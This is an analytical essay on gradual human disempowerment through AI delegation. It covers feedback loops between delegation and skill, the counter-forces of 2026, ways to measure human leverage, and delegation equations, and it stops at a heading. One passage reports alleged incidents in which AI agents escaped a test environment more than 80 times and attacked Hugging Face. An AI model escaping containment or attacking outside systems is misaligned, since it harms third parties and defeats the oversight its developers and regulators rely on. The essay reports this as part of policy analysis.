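How long AI can cover for lost skill depends partly on who maintains it. Hannover Messe's *Leveraging AI, Preserving Human Expertise* (2026) reports an argument by Jin Gerlach of the University of Passau and Donald Lange that AI systems go out of date as data and processes change, and that firms may then need the expertise AI had made seem less valuable. If so, the trap would return after a long delay, when a firm has to renew its system and has nobody left who can judge the new one. But this assumes that people will still do the renewing. If AI systems can reliably update and check themselves, firms may never face that shortage,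 and their performance would give them no reason to rebuild the lost skills.

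## Counter-forces that the maps leave out

A map that contains only reinforcing loops will predict runaway change whatever numbers go into it, because it includes nothing to counteract that change. Jedlička made roughly this complaint about the gradual disempowerment thesis. Answering it requires adding the missing balancing loops and working out what triggers each one, who acts and how long they take. The delays below are rough judgements.

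| Counter-force | Trigger | Who acts | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures force practice | The AI breaks down or disappears | Managers and workers | An unpredictable wait, then months or years of relearning |
| Duties to keep skills | Signs that skill is falling | Regulators and professional bodies | Years |
| AI that builds skill | Poor results without AI | Employers, schools and designers | Weeks to months |
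| Scarcity of experts | Rising pay for the experts who remain | Trainees and employers | As long as training takes |
| Backlash and regulation | Visible harm, or fear of it | Parents, voters, officials and courts | Months to years |
| Coordination among developers | Shared alarm about the pace of AI | AI companies | Unknown |

A counter-force closes a feedback loop only if it changes how much people delegate to AI or the terms on which they do so. A protest or lawsuit that has changed neither is at most part of a loop.

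### Failures that force people to practise

delegation →(+) harm when the AI fails →(+) unaided practice →(+) skill →(−) delegation

The accounting firm AccComp went through most of this loop when it lost its software and its accountants had to relearn the work.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulates the effect of such failures on 100 people. Each person has a skill level between 0 and 1, starting at about 0.8. At each step, a person either hands the task to AI and loses a little skill, or works alone and gains some. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The AI's ability stays at 0.9, but in some runs the AI fails at random and everyone has to work alone for a step.

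| Steps on which the AI is unavailable | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.160 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

People whose AI fails a quarter of the time end up 2.7 times as skilled as people whose AI never fails. Park and colleagues call this antifragility, meaning that a system benefits from disorder. The term overstates the benefit, because even the group with the most failures loses more than half of its original skill.

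The result also depends on strong assumptions. Failures do no damage in the model, and everyone loses access at once, so nobody can switch to another company's AI. New people join with the current average skill, so schools do not make up for what the previous generation lost. When Park and colleagues gave newcomers a fixed skill of 0.5 instead, skill still declined, but more slowly. With failures on 20 percent of steps, the improvement ranges from 1.2-fold to 11-fold, depending on how fast people forget and how many tasks the AI covers. The supplement describes a run with 5 percent failures in which skill settles near 0.35, more than twice the figure in the main text. The direction of the effect is therefore much more believable than the figure of 2.7.

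The simulation does not contain the whole loop either. Park and colleagues tested the link from failures to practice, but they set the failure rate themselves, so more delegation does not lead to more failures or more harm, and a failure does not lower anyone's opinion of the AI.

Few employers would keep a system that was down a quarter of the time, and failures on 5 percent of steps raise skill only from 0.127 to 0.160. This counter-force will therefore weaken as AI becomes more reliable, and people will be less prepared when it does fail.

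### Required practice and AI that teaches

Regulators and employers can make people practise without waiting for a failure.

skill →(−) concern about lost skill →(+) required practice →(+) skill

Aviation has a mild version of planned practice. Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly by hand more when their workload is low. In their simulation, working without AI one day in five raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, and two days in five raises it to 0.528. Random failures that leave people unaided for about as long as one day in five produce a similar final skill. Planned practice therefore seems clearly better, since people can choose a day when mistakes will do little harm. But even two days in five leaves skill well below its starting level of 0.8.

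Such duties work best if they start before the skill is lost. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, points out that restricting delegation does not immediately restore a skill. A hospital that waited until its radiologists had forgotten how to read scans would have to accept worse readings while they relearned, and its managers would be tempted to drop the requirement.

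AI can also build skill while people use it, as the chatbot with safeguards in the Turkish school trial suggests. But a good tutor is not a balancing loop by itself. Someone has to notice that skill is falling and change how people use the AI:

skill →(−) errors on unaided tests →(+) use of AI for coaching →(+) skill

In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) recommend that employers get that signal by introducing random errors or tests and rewarding workers who stay vigilant. Their team at MIT spent three years studying how companies use generative AI, with interviews and workshops at more than fifty companies. These checks could reveal a loss of skill within weeks, but they also take time away from production, so a firm in a capability trap would probably cut them early.

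### The price of scarce expertise

If delegation leaves a profession short of experts, their pay should rise and attract more people into training.

number of experts →(−) pay for experts →(+) people in training →(+) number of experts

Critics of World3 complained that it left out price responses of this kind. The loop is slow, because someone who decides to become a surgeon today will not be one for a decade or more. In the meantime, high pay gives employers another reason to use AI:

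pay for experts →(+) delegation →(−) trainee posts →(+) number of experts →(−) pay for experts

This second loop is reinforcing. Which loop dominates depends on how well AI can replace the missing experts. If the law requires a human engineer to approve a bridge, employers have to pay engineers more, and the shortage should eventually correct itself. If AI can do the whole job and nobody requires a human, pay may never rise, because employers can get the work done without hiring more experts.

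None of the major events of 2026 tests this, because a shortage of experts would appear only when today's experienced workers retire.

### The school moratoriums

The most familiar counter-force is public opposition.

delegation →(+) visible or expected harm →(+) public opposition →(+) limits on delegation →(−) delegation

The clearest case in 2026 came from schools. In March, New York City proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the city shelved the draft and paused software purchases over the summer, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). On 2 September, the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool to eighth grade. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium the same day for all of its roughly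 378,000 students.

New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Its exceptions include students with disabilities and English learners. Up to 50,000 high school students can join teacher-supervised pilots with tight time limits. One math tool, for example, coaches students step by step for at most 20 minutes a week. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI, but Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that the city would bar them from using it for grading.

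This loop closed about six months after New York's draft, when the terms of delegation changed for almost a million children. Concern about skill was also part of the reason. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need to wrestle with hard problems on their own, and New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that AI makes it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves. The city did not wait for proof of harm. In a press conference transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office (2026), Mamdani argued that he had yet to see independent research showing that AI benefits younger pupils. Requiring proof of benefit makes the loop much faster, though it may also block tools that would have helped.

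It is unclear whether children now use less AI overall. Los Angeles blocks it on school laptops and tablets, but Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, notes that students can still use chatbots on their own devices at home. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that even at school, search engines and graphics tools now have generative AI built in. Los Angeles told students not to interact with AI summaries in search results, but this rule is hard to enforce and doesn't stop them from reading the summaries.

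The limits may not last, either. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and within months New York's then chancellor was ready to embrace it. A ban, a reversal and another ban look a little like the oscillation caused by a delay in a feedback loop, though two bans are too few to establish a cycle, and this time organised groups of parents and teachers would oppose a reversal. The loop has closed in these two large districts, but most American districts have not followed.

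### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe, especially for children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and damaging users' critical thinking. Some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it already has age-specific protections and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Oregon filed its own child-safety suit in November (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

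These suits are too recent to have closed the loop. State litigation against Meta over children's safety suggests how long that could take. It began in 2023, and Meta agreed to settle in August 2026 for $18 billion (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A similar wait would put a settlement with OpenAI in 2029. OpenAI may respond sooner to the threat of losing. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued, although it could have been planning that anyway.

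Even if the plaintiffs won every claim, people might not delegate less to AI. Most of the claims concern dangerous or deceptive behaviour, and people would have more reason to consult a chatbot instead of a doctor if its medical advice were safe. The suits could therefore protect users well without weakening the disempowerment loops. The claims about critical thinking and self-improving models are exceptions, but they are probably among the hardest to win.

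### Agent incidents and the White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The state also alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations.

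Oversight at OpenAI has changed somewhat since the attack. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company announced that four outside organisations would examine its work from the inside. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delegation did not slow down. On 1 October, less than three months after the attack, OpenAI began adding a new system of autonomous agents to ChatGPT. The incidents also gave nobody a reason to practise a skill, because people can respond to a misbehaving AI system by asking for a better-behaved one, whereas they have to do the task themselves when a system stops working.

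The federal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

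As of early December 2026, neither deadline has passed, so this loop is still open. If the companies meet both, the accord will have taken about four months to change the terms on which they develop AI, which is fast for a government. The accord doesn't limit how much work or decision-making people hand over to AI. Like the lawsuits, it could make delegation safer and so more attractive.

### Can developers slow down together?

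Companies that feel forced to race could agree to stop racing.

pace of AI development →(+) developers' shared alarm →(+) agreement to slow down →(−) pace of AI development

A slowdown would act directly on the competition loop. But when the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported one, chatbot subscribers sued, arguing that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

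Public support for a slowdown has not led to an agreed one, so the loop has not closed. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may weaken the link from alarm to agreement, because lawyers will tell executives to avoid the subject. A formal antitrust exemption looks unlikely to get much expert support. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

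The subscribers also have a point. Antitrust law exists because companies that agree to hold back a product usually do it to raise prices, and a court can't easily tell whether a safety agreement is sincere. The suit also shows that public pressure works in both directions, since some people want AI out of their children's classrooms and others want better chatbots for their money.

### The same process may weaken the counter-forces

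Kulveit and colleagues would reply that none of these counter-forces is independent of the process it is supposed to stop. Regulators need people who understand AI systems well enough to challenge the companies that build them. If agencies hand their own analysis to AI, they may lose those people:

delegation →(−) regulators' expertise →(+) limits on delegation →(−) delegation

Delegating decisions to AI creates a reinforcing loop when it weakens the regulators who could limit it. Suppose competition raises the delegated share of decisions by 6 percentage points a year, while regulators at full strength could lower it by 10. The share falls if they act now, but if they first lose half their effectiveness, they can lower it by only 5 points a year, and it keeps rising. So evidence that a counter-force worked in 2026 is not good evidence that it would work in 2036.

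Voters might similarly lose leverage if governments come to depend less on their work and taxes. How much this matters depends on the kind of power people use. The parents in New York turned up at meetings and put pressure on an elected mayor, without threatening to strike or withhold taxes. They could still do this if AI had taken their jobs, whereas a union that relies on the threat of a strike has much more to lose from automation. The parents' influence would be more vulnerable to AI that manipulates opinion, or to an end to competitive elections.

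I find no sign in these events that AI has already weakened the regulators. But California's allegations show that officials depend on the companies for information, which is a related problem. If OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, a state agency had little chance of noticing it first.

### Did institutions respond to people in the first place?

Another objection is that the thesis starts from too healthy a baseline. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. People's ability to follow public affairs may also have been slipping. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults in the lowest literacy group rose from 19 percent in 2017 to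 28 percent in 2023, and chatbots cannot explain much of either this rise or the earlier policy finding.

The objection changes the model's starting values but does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who claim only that institutions serve people to some degree. If people have less influence than the thesis supposes, AI has less to take away, and some losses that people blame on AI would have happened without it. But the counter-forces would also start weaker, and a society that already struggles to correct its mistakes would reach the point of no return sooner.

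The objection is too broad if it means that institutions don't respond to people at all. Gilens and Page studied national policy, where average and wealthy citizens often want the same thing, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. New York's school system reversed its position on its guidelines within six months of proposing them. Responsiveness seems to vary widely with the level of government and who the opponents are, so a model should not give a whole country a single value for it.

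### Judging whether a counter-force is strong and fast enough

These questions apply to any balancing loop that someone proposes to add to the map.

- **Will the trigger come in time?** A breakdown may come only after everyone who could do the work has retired. A scheduled test of unaided skill can come next month.
- **How far will delegation get during the delay?** If AI makes 10 percent of an organisation's decisions and that share grows by 30 percent a year, a limit that takes three years to arrive finds it at 22 percent. One that takes six years finds it at 48 percent.
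- **Does the response grow with the problem?** A fixed rule of one AI-free day a week stays the same size however much skill people lose. A rule that adds practice whenever test scores fall would grow with the loss.
- **Do the people who act depend on something that delegation removes?** An inspector who can check an AI system's work only with the help of that same system is a poor safeguard.
- **Can people get round it?** A limit in one city or company may simply move the work to another.
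- **Does it reduce dependence, or only make dependence safer?** Better monitoring of AI agents could prevent a great many accidents while people hand over more decisions every year.

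## Measuring human leverage and institutional competence

Whether a counter-force can keep up with growing delegation to AI depends partly on how much leverage people still have and how well regulators can do their jobs. Neither has a standard unit. System dynamics modellers call such quantities soft variables and have argued for decades about whether to put numbers on them.

### Why modellers include what they can't measure

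Forrester argued in *Industrial Dynamics* that leaving a factor out of a model amounts to setting its effect to zero, which he called "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". For example, a hospital model with no variable for staff morale behaves like one in which morale has no effect. Sterman (2002) defends this principle in *All models are wrong*, but criticizes modellers who use it as an excuse to ignore existing data.

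The Systems Thinker's *Modeling “Soft” Variables* argues that a poor measurement is usually off by a similar amount every month, whereas a missing feedback loop makes the model's error grow over time.

Errors in a model's links can grow over time even when errors in its starting values do not. Suppose a quantity grows by 5 percent a year. If a modeller starts it 10 percent too high, the estimate is still 10 percent too high after 30 years. If the modeller gets the starting value right but sets the growth rate at 3 percent, the estimate after 30 years is 44 percent too low. A rough measurement of human leverage may therefore distort a projection less than a rough guess at how leverage affects other variables.

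### Coyle's objection

Coyle argued in a 1999 keynote address, *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (followed by a journal paper in 2000), that quantifying vague factors can mislead people more than a diagram would. William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's world model on similar grounds in the 1970s.

Modellers often represent soft factors as multipliers. A firm's new orders might equal its normal orders times multipliers for customer satisfaction, quality and price. If each multiplier is 0.5, orders fall to an eighth of normal. But if customers react only to whichever factor is worst, orders fall by half, and the model's answer is four times too small. Coyle had seen models with as many as ten multipliers, where the same mistake would make the answer about 500 times too small.

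Some numbers also have no clear meaning. Coyle asked what a score of 0.5 would mean for a utility company's ability to carry out its emergency plans for the Year 2000 computer bug. It could mean that half the plans would work, or that every plan would half work, though it is unclear what a half-working plan would be.

Coyle's main example is a 1977 simulation of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation. In the theory behind it, rulers who feel their prestige slipping order more monuments. This takes people away from farming, and the resulting hunger leads the rulers to build even more. Coyle thought the diagram of this loop was useful, but saw "not a shred of evidence" for numbers the simulation needed, such as the 75 years over which the rulers averaged their monument building. In the simulation, about 3 million people die within ten years and almost nobody is left by 820. Archaeologists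 have found little evidence that ordinary people died out suddenly, and millions of Maya live in Guatemala today.

This example partly supports the other side. Nobody could have seen from the diagram that the loop would wipe out a population in a decade. The absurd result suggests that something is missing, perhaps that hungry labourers would have refused to build or moved away. But because so many of the numbers were invented, it is hard to tell whether the theory or the numbers were wrong.

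### Homer and Oliva's reply

Homer and Oliva (2001) replied in *Maps and models in system dynamics* that simulation nearly always adds value, because modellers can test a simulation formally but can rarely draw reliable conclusions about behaviour from a map alone. Even when a model is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, it can show which information would make one possible. They recommended simulation whenever the stakes are significant and there is enough time and money.

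Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, agreed with much of this but doubted that the benefit always justified the cost. He thought the risks probably outweighed the benefit when a model contained several poorly understood soft relationships. He also pointed out that both sides were relying largely on personal experience and anecdotes.

A project in London gives each side some support. *Dealing with soft variables and data scarcity* (Pluchinotta, Zhou and Zimmermann, 2024) describes a model of how often people in Thamesmead, an area undergoing regeneration, use its parks and other natural spaces. Most of the important variables were soft, such as how safe residents feel. The team listed about 40 items to quantify and, after searching for studies and datasets, still had no numbers for about 25. It sent forms to 11 academics, and five replied, mostly suggesting papers to read instead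 of giving values. Local participants wanted the researchers to tell them the numbers, which did not exist. Quantifying the model took about a year.

The simulation still changed how the participants saw the problem. In the simulation, making the spaces safer and easier to reach did little by itself, while involving residents in the design and paying for the extra maintenance did more. Pluchinotta and colleagues do not consider the sizes of these effects reliable, but the participants became more willing to investigate them. Homer and Oliva would count this as a success. Coyle could reply that the ranking of the strategies depended partly on experts' guesses, so the participants may have become interested in the wrong strategies.

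Homer later proposed a compromise in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. Work would get an A if it had strong evidence for its causal links, matched historical data and allowed reliable testing. A diagram could get a B at best, because nobody can test it formally. A simulation without strong evidence for its links or its behaviour would get a C, and might be no more reliable than a good diagram. By contrast, the System Dynamics Society's *Why we do not always simulate* argues that projects without simulations or numerical data can be just as rigorous.

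On Homer's scale, a simulation of gradual disempowerment would probably get a C today. The evidence for many of its causal links is weak, and most of the decline it would have to match hasn't happened. Such a model could still be worth building to find out what to measure.

### Defining human leverage and splitting it into parts

A modeller first has to define leverage as a quantity that can rise and fall. One possible definition is how much an institution would lose if people withheld their work, taxes or cooperation for a month. This keeps leverage separate from how well the institution treats people, so citizens whose government looks after them only because its ministers are kind would not count as having more leverage.

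The argument of Kulveit and colleagues suggests four parts, each of which needs its own indicator.

| Part of human leverage | Possible indicator | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of national income | Recessions, or growth in industries that employ few people |
| Share of tax from wages | Payroll tax and income tax on wages, as a percentage of revenue | New tariffs, or a stock market boom that raises tax on capital gains |
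| Ability to strike or refuse | Output lost for each day that staff stay away | Large stockpiles, or a law against strikes |
| Cost of replacing people | Cost of doing the work with AI, including checks and mistakes, relative to wages | AI companies selling below cost |

Counting strikes would be a poor measure of the third part, because a union that can credibly threaten to strike may never need to.

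### What the current figures show

Labour's share of income is the easiest part of human leverage to track. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This put 2026 on track to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low but uses a different measure, so the gap of more than three points between the two figures does not show a fall from one quarter to the next.

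AI can't explain most of the long decline in labour's share of income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that labour's share of nonfarm business income fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. The share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so about nine points of this 12.5-point fall came before today's AI. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001.

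Labour's share can also rise while workers lose leverage. Suppose workers and owners each receive $50 of income. In a recession, wages fall to $48 and owners' income to $40. Workers now get about 55 percent of the total, even though more people are looking for jobs and employers can replace staff more easily. High pay for a few AI engineers could similarly keep labour's share high while most people's leverage fell.

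A figure from Google is more direct evidence on whether AI can replace people, though it covers only one company. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The percentage of changes that people contribute to depends heavily on what counts as a change. Suppose people contribute to 88 of every 100 changes, and AI agents then start making another 100 trivial changes by themselves. The percentage would drop to 44 even though people were doing the same work. It could also stay at 88 while the typical human contribution shrinks from a day of design to a one-line request. If almost anyone could write that request, the people who write it would have little leverage.

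### Putting the parts on a scale

Modellers often turn a soft variable into an index that equals 1 at a chosen starting point. If the index for labour's share is set to 1 at the 1960 level, it is now 0.81. If it is set to 1 at 57 percent, the top of the share's usual range since 2010, it is now 0.94. Neither figure is the fraction of their leverage that workers have kept, so a modeller still has to work out what effect a given fall in the index has.

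Combining several indexes is riskier. McLucas, in *Incorporating Soft Variables Into System Dynamics Models*, criticises a training simulator that calculated an organisation's performance by multiplying its employees' qualifications by their motivation, even though nobody had established that these could share a scale. The paper describing the simulator had passed peer review. McLucas proposes scaling soft influences from 0 to 1 and adding them with weights that sum to 1, but acknowledges that their effects may not be additive.

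Suppose the four parts of human leverage are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.30, averaging them gives 0.75, and taking the weakest gives 0.6. Taking the strongest, 0.9, can also be justified, because people who can no longer strike may still have power over a government that needs their taxes.

The components of human leverage are usually better measured separately than combined into one score. The map of disempowerment already has different arrows for workers' bargaining power and for the state's dependence on wage taxes. If both arrows used one combined score, a fall in wage taxes would also appear to weaken unions.

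### Drawing the curve and then varying it

The next step is to draw a curve that links leverage to something it affects, such as the strength of limits on delegation. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Ford and Sterman, 1997) describes how to get such curves from people who know a process well, with a team developing a computer chip as its example. The experts consider one relationship at a time. Each expert pictures what happens, describes it in words, marks a few anchor points (values they have good reason to trust), and draws the curve between them. The experts compare curves only after drawing their own, and they discuss why the curves differ without being pushed to agree.

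Keating's *Issues to Consider While Developing a System Dynamics Model* (1999) includes a checklist for these curves. Each curve should represent a single effect and give sensible values at the extremes. A curve that rises and then falls probably needs to be split in two.

In the leverage example, the limits have their original strength when the index is 1. We also assume they disappear when the index reaches 0, although a constitutional rule might last longer. Three quite different curves pass through both points. In the table, L is the leverage index and E is the strength of the limits.

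| Shape | Equation | E when L = 0.8 | E when L = 0.5 | Delegation grows if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits weaken early | E = L³ | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Straight line | E = L | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Limits weaken late | E = 1 − (1 − L)³ | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

The last column uses the earlier example in which competition adds 6 percentage points a year to delegation and full-strength limits remove 10. Delegation therefore grows whenever E is below 0.6.

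If leverage were 0.81, it would already be past the turning point on the first curve but far from it on the third. A more precise figure for labour's share would hardly help. Researchers could learn much more by studying whether limits survive a moderate loss of leverage in industries where unions have weakened. Homer and Oliva expected this kind of guidance from an uncertain model. Coyle's warning would apply to anyone who published only the straight line and its turning point of 0.60.

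### Measuring institutional competence

Here, an institution is competent if its people can do its essential work and judge the AI's work without help from AI. Three indicators measure different parts of this competence: scores on tests taken without AI, how often staff justifiably override the AI, and how long the institution takes to restore service without it.

A written test may miss much of the skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish declarative knowledge, such as knowing the rules, from procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out the task. A tax office could test both by giving staff a real file to complete without AI. Scores could still change even if skill did not, because the files were easier or only the most confident people volunteered. Similarly, a change in patients may have affected the Polish colonoscopy results.

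Override rates need even more care, because justified overrides can fall when the AI improves, even if staff catch the same share of its errors. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Staff override 40 recommendations, including 30 of the wrong ones, so they catch 60 percent of the errors. The next year a better system gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong, and staff catch 6, which is still 60 percent.

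The share of errors caught is therefore a better indicator than the number of justified overrides. The institution should also count how often staff reject correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Both measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong, which gets harder once the AI is better than the people checking it. Planting known errors helps, provided they resemble the mistakes the AI makes.

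An institution can measure its recovery time by switching off its AI and timing how long it takes to restore normal service. The drill has to exclude every AI system, because an office that switched to another company's chatbot could recover within an hour without any human skill. The result also depends on how busy the day is and how many spare staff there are. At the accounting firm AccComp, relearning took about two years.

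### Careful work as an early sign

Tests and drills take people away from their work, so an institution may want measures it can check more often. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide the careful work that preserves skill into three facets: activity awareness, competence maintenance and output assessment. They found these through interviews and did not score them numerically, but an institution could base a measure on each one.

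A manager could measure activity awareness by stopping an accountant halfway through a file and asking what the software has just done and why. For competence maintenance, the manager could check who has passed a short test on this year's tax rules. For output assessment, the manager could measure the share of planted errors that accountants find before a report goes to the client.

These measures are only a proxy for skill. Careful work is part of the flow that fills the stock of skill, so it can change long before the stock does. An expert who stops training may remain good at the job for years, and a newcomer may attend every course and still be unable to do it. People can also improve their scores without learning anything. If managers reward attendance, for example, accountants may sit through training without listening.

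The delay between careful work and skill also makes the proxy useful. AccComp's accountants would probably have scored badly on all three facets well before the firm dropped its software, while their clients were still getting correct reports.

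## Equations for the delegation and skill loop

To predict an institution's future skill, a modeller needs a measurement of its current skill and equations for how delegation and skill affect each other. Three papers from 2026 provide such equations. The symbols κ, α, β and δ mean different things in different models.

### When delegation follows performance

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks, gives some of them to AI, and sees how well each batch turns out. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks that go to AI. The AI's skill, θₐ, is fixed and measured on the same scale. Work done with skill θ has an error of (1 − θ)², so a skill of 0.4 gives an error of 0.36.

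dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the skill equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which comes only from tasks the person does alone and slows as less remains to be learned. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, and Δ sets its strength. In the delegation equation, the bracketed term is the person's error minus the AI's. Delegation therefore grows when the AI does better work than the person and shrinks when it does worse, at a speed set by κ. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

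Together, the equations form the reinforcing loop between delegation and skill shown in the earlier maps. The person in the model considers only current results and ignores how delegation affects future skill.

If delegation never changes, there is no loop, and skill settles at the level where learning balances forgetting:

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

Every starting skill between 0 and 1 leads to this level. When delegation responds to performance, the system instead has two stable end states, one where the person has full skill and delegates nothing, and one where the person has no skill and delegates everything.

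A saddle point lies between them, at θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). Both equations equal zero there, but almost any nudge sends the person away towards one end or the other. A curve through the saddle point divides the two basins of attraction. People who start above the curve, with more delegation, end with no skill, and people who start below it end with full skill.

Huang and Vishnoi prove this in three steps. First, they show that near the interior rest point, more delegation slows learning and less skill speeds up delegation, which makes the point a saddle. They then rule out closed cycles by multiplying both equations by 1/[θ(1 − θ)p(1 − p)], which changes the speed along each path but not its route. In the rescaled system, any patch of starting points keeps shrinking, but the area inside a closed cycle would have to stay the same. Finally, they show that someone who starts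 with less skill and more delegation than another person never catches up. The boundary must therefore be a single curve, and more skilled people can delegate more before crossing it.

### Working the default case

Huang and Vishnoi's default settings are θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2, which put the saddle point at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third. A spreadsheet is enough to follow the paths. For a person with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 0.3 of their tasks, the rates of change are

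dθ/dt = 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.043

dp/dt = 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.069

After a step of 0.1 time units, skill is about 0.404 and delegation about 0.307. Repeating the calculation with small steps gives the table below. The time units don't correspond to months or years, because Huang and Vishnoi chose the settings to show the general pattern of behaviour and did not estimate them from data.

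| Time | Skill (delegation) from a start of 0.1 | Skill (delegation) from a start of 0.3 | Skill with delegation fixed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 (0.10) | 0.40 (0.30) | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 (0.11) | 0.43 (0.41) | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.55) | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.76 (0.02) | 0.29 (0.78) | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.82 (0.01) | 0.18 (0.96) | 0.53 |

The person who starts by delegating 0.1 of their tasks soon becomes more skilled than the AI, stops using it, and moves toward full skill. For the person who starts at 0.3, skill rises only briefly, to about 0.43, before delegation outpaces learning. It then falls toward zero at a slowing rate, taking about 5 time units to drop from 0.1 to 0.05 and about 10 more to reach 0.025. If a rule fixed delegation at 0.3, the same person's skill would settle near 0.54. The growth in delegation therefore causes this decline, and a cap would be enough to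 prevent it.

Tracing the boundary numerically shows how much initial delegation different people can tolerate.

| Starting skill | Initial delegation above which skill heads for zero |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 |

The last row is surprising because someone with a skill of 0.8 does much better work than this AI. That person does cut back on delegating, but if they start by delegating 70 percent of their tasks, their skill falls below the AI's before they have cut back far enough.

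Better AI lowers the boundary. If θₐ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even the person who started at 0.1 loses their skill after it peaks at about 0.51. The person may also take longer to notice any harm. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse work than they would have done without it. In the default case with an initial delegation of 0.3, the early advantage lasts only about a quarter of a time unit. The advantage must end by the time the same person, practising alone, would have matched the AI. From a starting skill of 0.4, matching the AI alone takes 0.7 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5, and about 11 if it is 0.9.

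The proof generously assumes that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfection and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If a person's skill could never exceed 0.7 and the AI's skill were 0.9, the person would still lose skill by delegating, but their work would be permanently better. The theorem about long-run losses therefore applies to tasks that people can eventually do better than AI, and AI progress is making those tasks rarer.

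### When a manager weighs output against skill

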